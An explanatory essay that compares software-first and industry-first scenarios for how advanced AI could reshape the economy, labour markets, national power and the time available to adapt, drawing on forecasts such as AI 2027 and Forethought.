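Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's records to reach the opposite conclusion. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. Naam's argument uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, while METR's report covers only Anthropic. The two companies may differ, or AI may be speeding up research without completing long tasks alone. Forecasts that move by years within months are weak evidence for any particular date. They also concern only what AI will be able to do, which is the first step toward economic effects.

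### Two paths compared

The industry-first path in the table assumes that there is no software explosion but that AI still becomes good enough to manage firms and run robots. The timings for the software-first path come from *AI 2027*, and those for the industry-first path come mainly from Binder and Forethought.

| | Software first | Industry first |
|---|---|---|
| What changes first | AI research, then programming and office work | Factories and building sites under AI direction, then robot production |
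| Lag before GDP moves | One to two years after AI takes over AI research | Possibly a one-time gain early on; four to five years from full automation to the first doubling |
| Workers affected | Programmers and office staff lose work; manual workers gain at first | Office staff move into manual work; robots later replace manual workers |
| What becomes scarce | Chips, electricity, skilled manual workers | Machinery, buildings, energy |
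| Who gains power | AI companies and the governments that control them | Countries that can build factories and power plants quickly |
| Early signs | Faster AI progress without faster growth in computing; weak hiring in office jobs | Rising orders for robots, machine tools and power equipment |

Forethought adds a third stage to the industrial path, after AI-directed workers and robot factories. In this stage, which it calls nanotechnology, very small machines would build a wide range of structures. Small things can reproduce faster, partly because they have more surface area relative to their weight and so can take in material more quickly. Some bacteria double within hours, though they are far simpler than machines that could rebuild an economy.

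The two accounts also differ on how easily people change jobs. Forethought assumes that office workers could roughly double the manual workforce by moving into it. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, cognitive jobs equal to about 13% of the labour force disappear, other occupations add jobs equal to only about 5%, and most of the other displaced workers are unemployed in 2030. This slow movement is why manual wages rise by a third. If people could switch as easily as Forethought assumes, output would rise more and manual wages less. Either outcome might be temporary, because an accountant who retrains as an electrician in 2029 could face competition from robots a few years later.

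Imas expects that once machines can do physical work too, scarcity will shift to services that people value for their human element, such as coffee from a barista. Patel replies that people would spend part of their income on goods from automated factories, but the factories would never buy the barista's coffee, so the human economy would be a shrinking share of the total. Imas concedes that economists lack the data on consumer demand that would help settle the question.

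Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports that Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI's abilities and use are growing, though other economic shocks could hide the early signals. Employment and wages in particular occupations could reveal more than GDP. If electricians' pay rose quickly while programmers' stagnated, that would fit the software-first path. The industrial path would become more likely if factory construction recovered from its present fall and robot sales grew much faster than now.

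### From software to science to industry

A software intelligence explosion could lead to an industrial explosion through what *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls a "technology explosion". AI researchers could work on cheaper motors, better batteries and robots that learn with fewer physical trials. Forethought estimates that robot technology currently takes one to four years to double in efficiency, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

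Forethought points out that some research needs so much physical equipment that it would have to wait for the industrial explosion to speed up. AI could direct human workers sooner, because this requires no advances in robotics. How quickly firms could introduce such direction would depend on regulation and on whether workers accepted constant monitoring.

The simple model of an automated sector growing inside today's economy gives a rough estimate of how much time a software explosion could save. With full automation and present production methods, output takes 4.7 years to double. If AI-directed workers produced enough to double investment in the new sector, the doubling time would fall to 3.6 years. If better methods also raised the sector's own growth rate from 0.56 to 1 a year, the low end of Binder's estimate for such methods, it would fall to 2.5 years. Under these assumptions, a software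 explosion could roughly halve the doubling time. It could save more time if it also brought forward the date when robots can do the work, which is when the calculation starts.

Industrial growth would supply more chips and electricity for AI. Software progress that had slowed on a fixed stock of chips could then speed up again, so AI might advance in two waves, one on existing chips and another when new factories add more. The second wave could come even without a software explosion, because ordinary AI progress could eventually produce capable robots, and the computing power they help build could accelerate AI research.

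### A lead in software or a lead in manufacturing

If AI makes ten years of progress in one year, a developer that is three months ahead has a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at the old pace. A rival government that saw this coming might attack the leader's data centres. Astral Codex Ten adds that the same danger could persuade both sides to agree on a joint project. A lead could shift power within a country too. In *AI 2027*, the White House worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful and sets up a joint oversight committee with the company.

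A short lead matters much less in manufacturing than in software. If output doubles every year, a country three months ahead of a rival on the same path has only 19% more output, while a country two years ahead has four times as much. The software leader could also lose its head start by building slowly, since most Western countries take far longer than China to build a robot factory.

For this reason, a state could lose the race to powerful AI and still win the industrial race, a possibility that Davidson and MacAskill discuss for Forethought. They also ask whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage. Such governments could plausibly gain one by overriding local objections to construction and holding down consumption, which is the largest deduction from Binder's growth rates. But the state that lost the software race would still need AI capable of running the factories. In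 *AI 2027*, China keeps up by stealing the leading American model.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter doubted that AI could make central planning work well. AI might calculate how many resources a table requires, but without markets it would struggle to find out how much people want tables. This is a serious problem for a consumer economy, but it matters less in the early years of an industrial explosion, when much of the output is machines that make more machines.

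Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world depends on how long it can keep its advantage. Suppose it starts with a quarter of world output and the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. If the leader's output doubled every year, it would produce more than everyone else combined after about 20 months. If it grew by 15% a year, it would need ten years, which would give other countries far more time to copy its methods or stop selling it materials.

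Davidson and MacAskill suggest that an economy twice the size of its rival's could have a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Rich economies take about that long to double at their usual growth rate, and most of that growth comes from better technology. The figure would be misleading for an economy that doubled by copying its existing factories, because it could make twice as many weapons but not more advanced ones.

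### Does the explosion matter?

In a November 2026 post on Noahpinion, Noah Smith argues that people in AI pay too much attention to whether there will be an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years even at the present steady pace, and he thinks robotics will probably follow. If an explosion is possible, halving the pace of progress would delay it only from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Smith thinks governments could slow AI if they were frightened enough, but could not stop it. He also doesn't expect safety research to keep up once an explosion starts.

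Speed determines how much time people and institutions have to adjust. Anthropic's model illustrates this for jobs. In normal times, about 7% of cognitive workers leave their jobs each year. If cognitive employment fell by 21.5% over ten years, employers could make the whole reduction by leaving about a third of those vacancies unfilled. If most of the fall came within two years, they would have to lay people off, and those workers would all be looking for new occupations at the same time.

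Mowshowitz makes a similar point about safety. He hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it arrived in 2027, and he wants more time to develop one. He also warns against plans that work only if AI arrives that soon.

A delay of two to five years could give a government time to set up income support before millions of people need it, or an office worker time to train for another job while still employed, even if Smith is right that the delay would not change whether very capable AI arrives.
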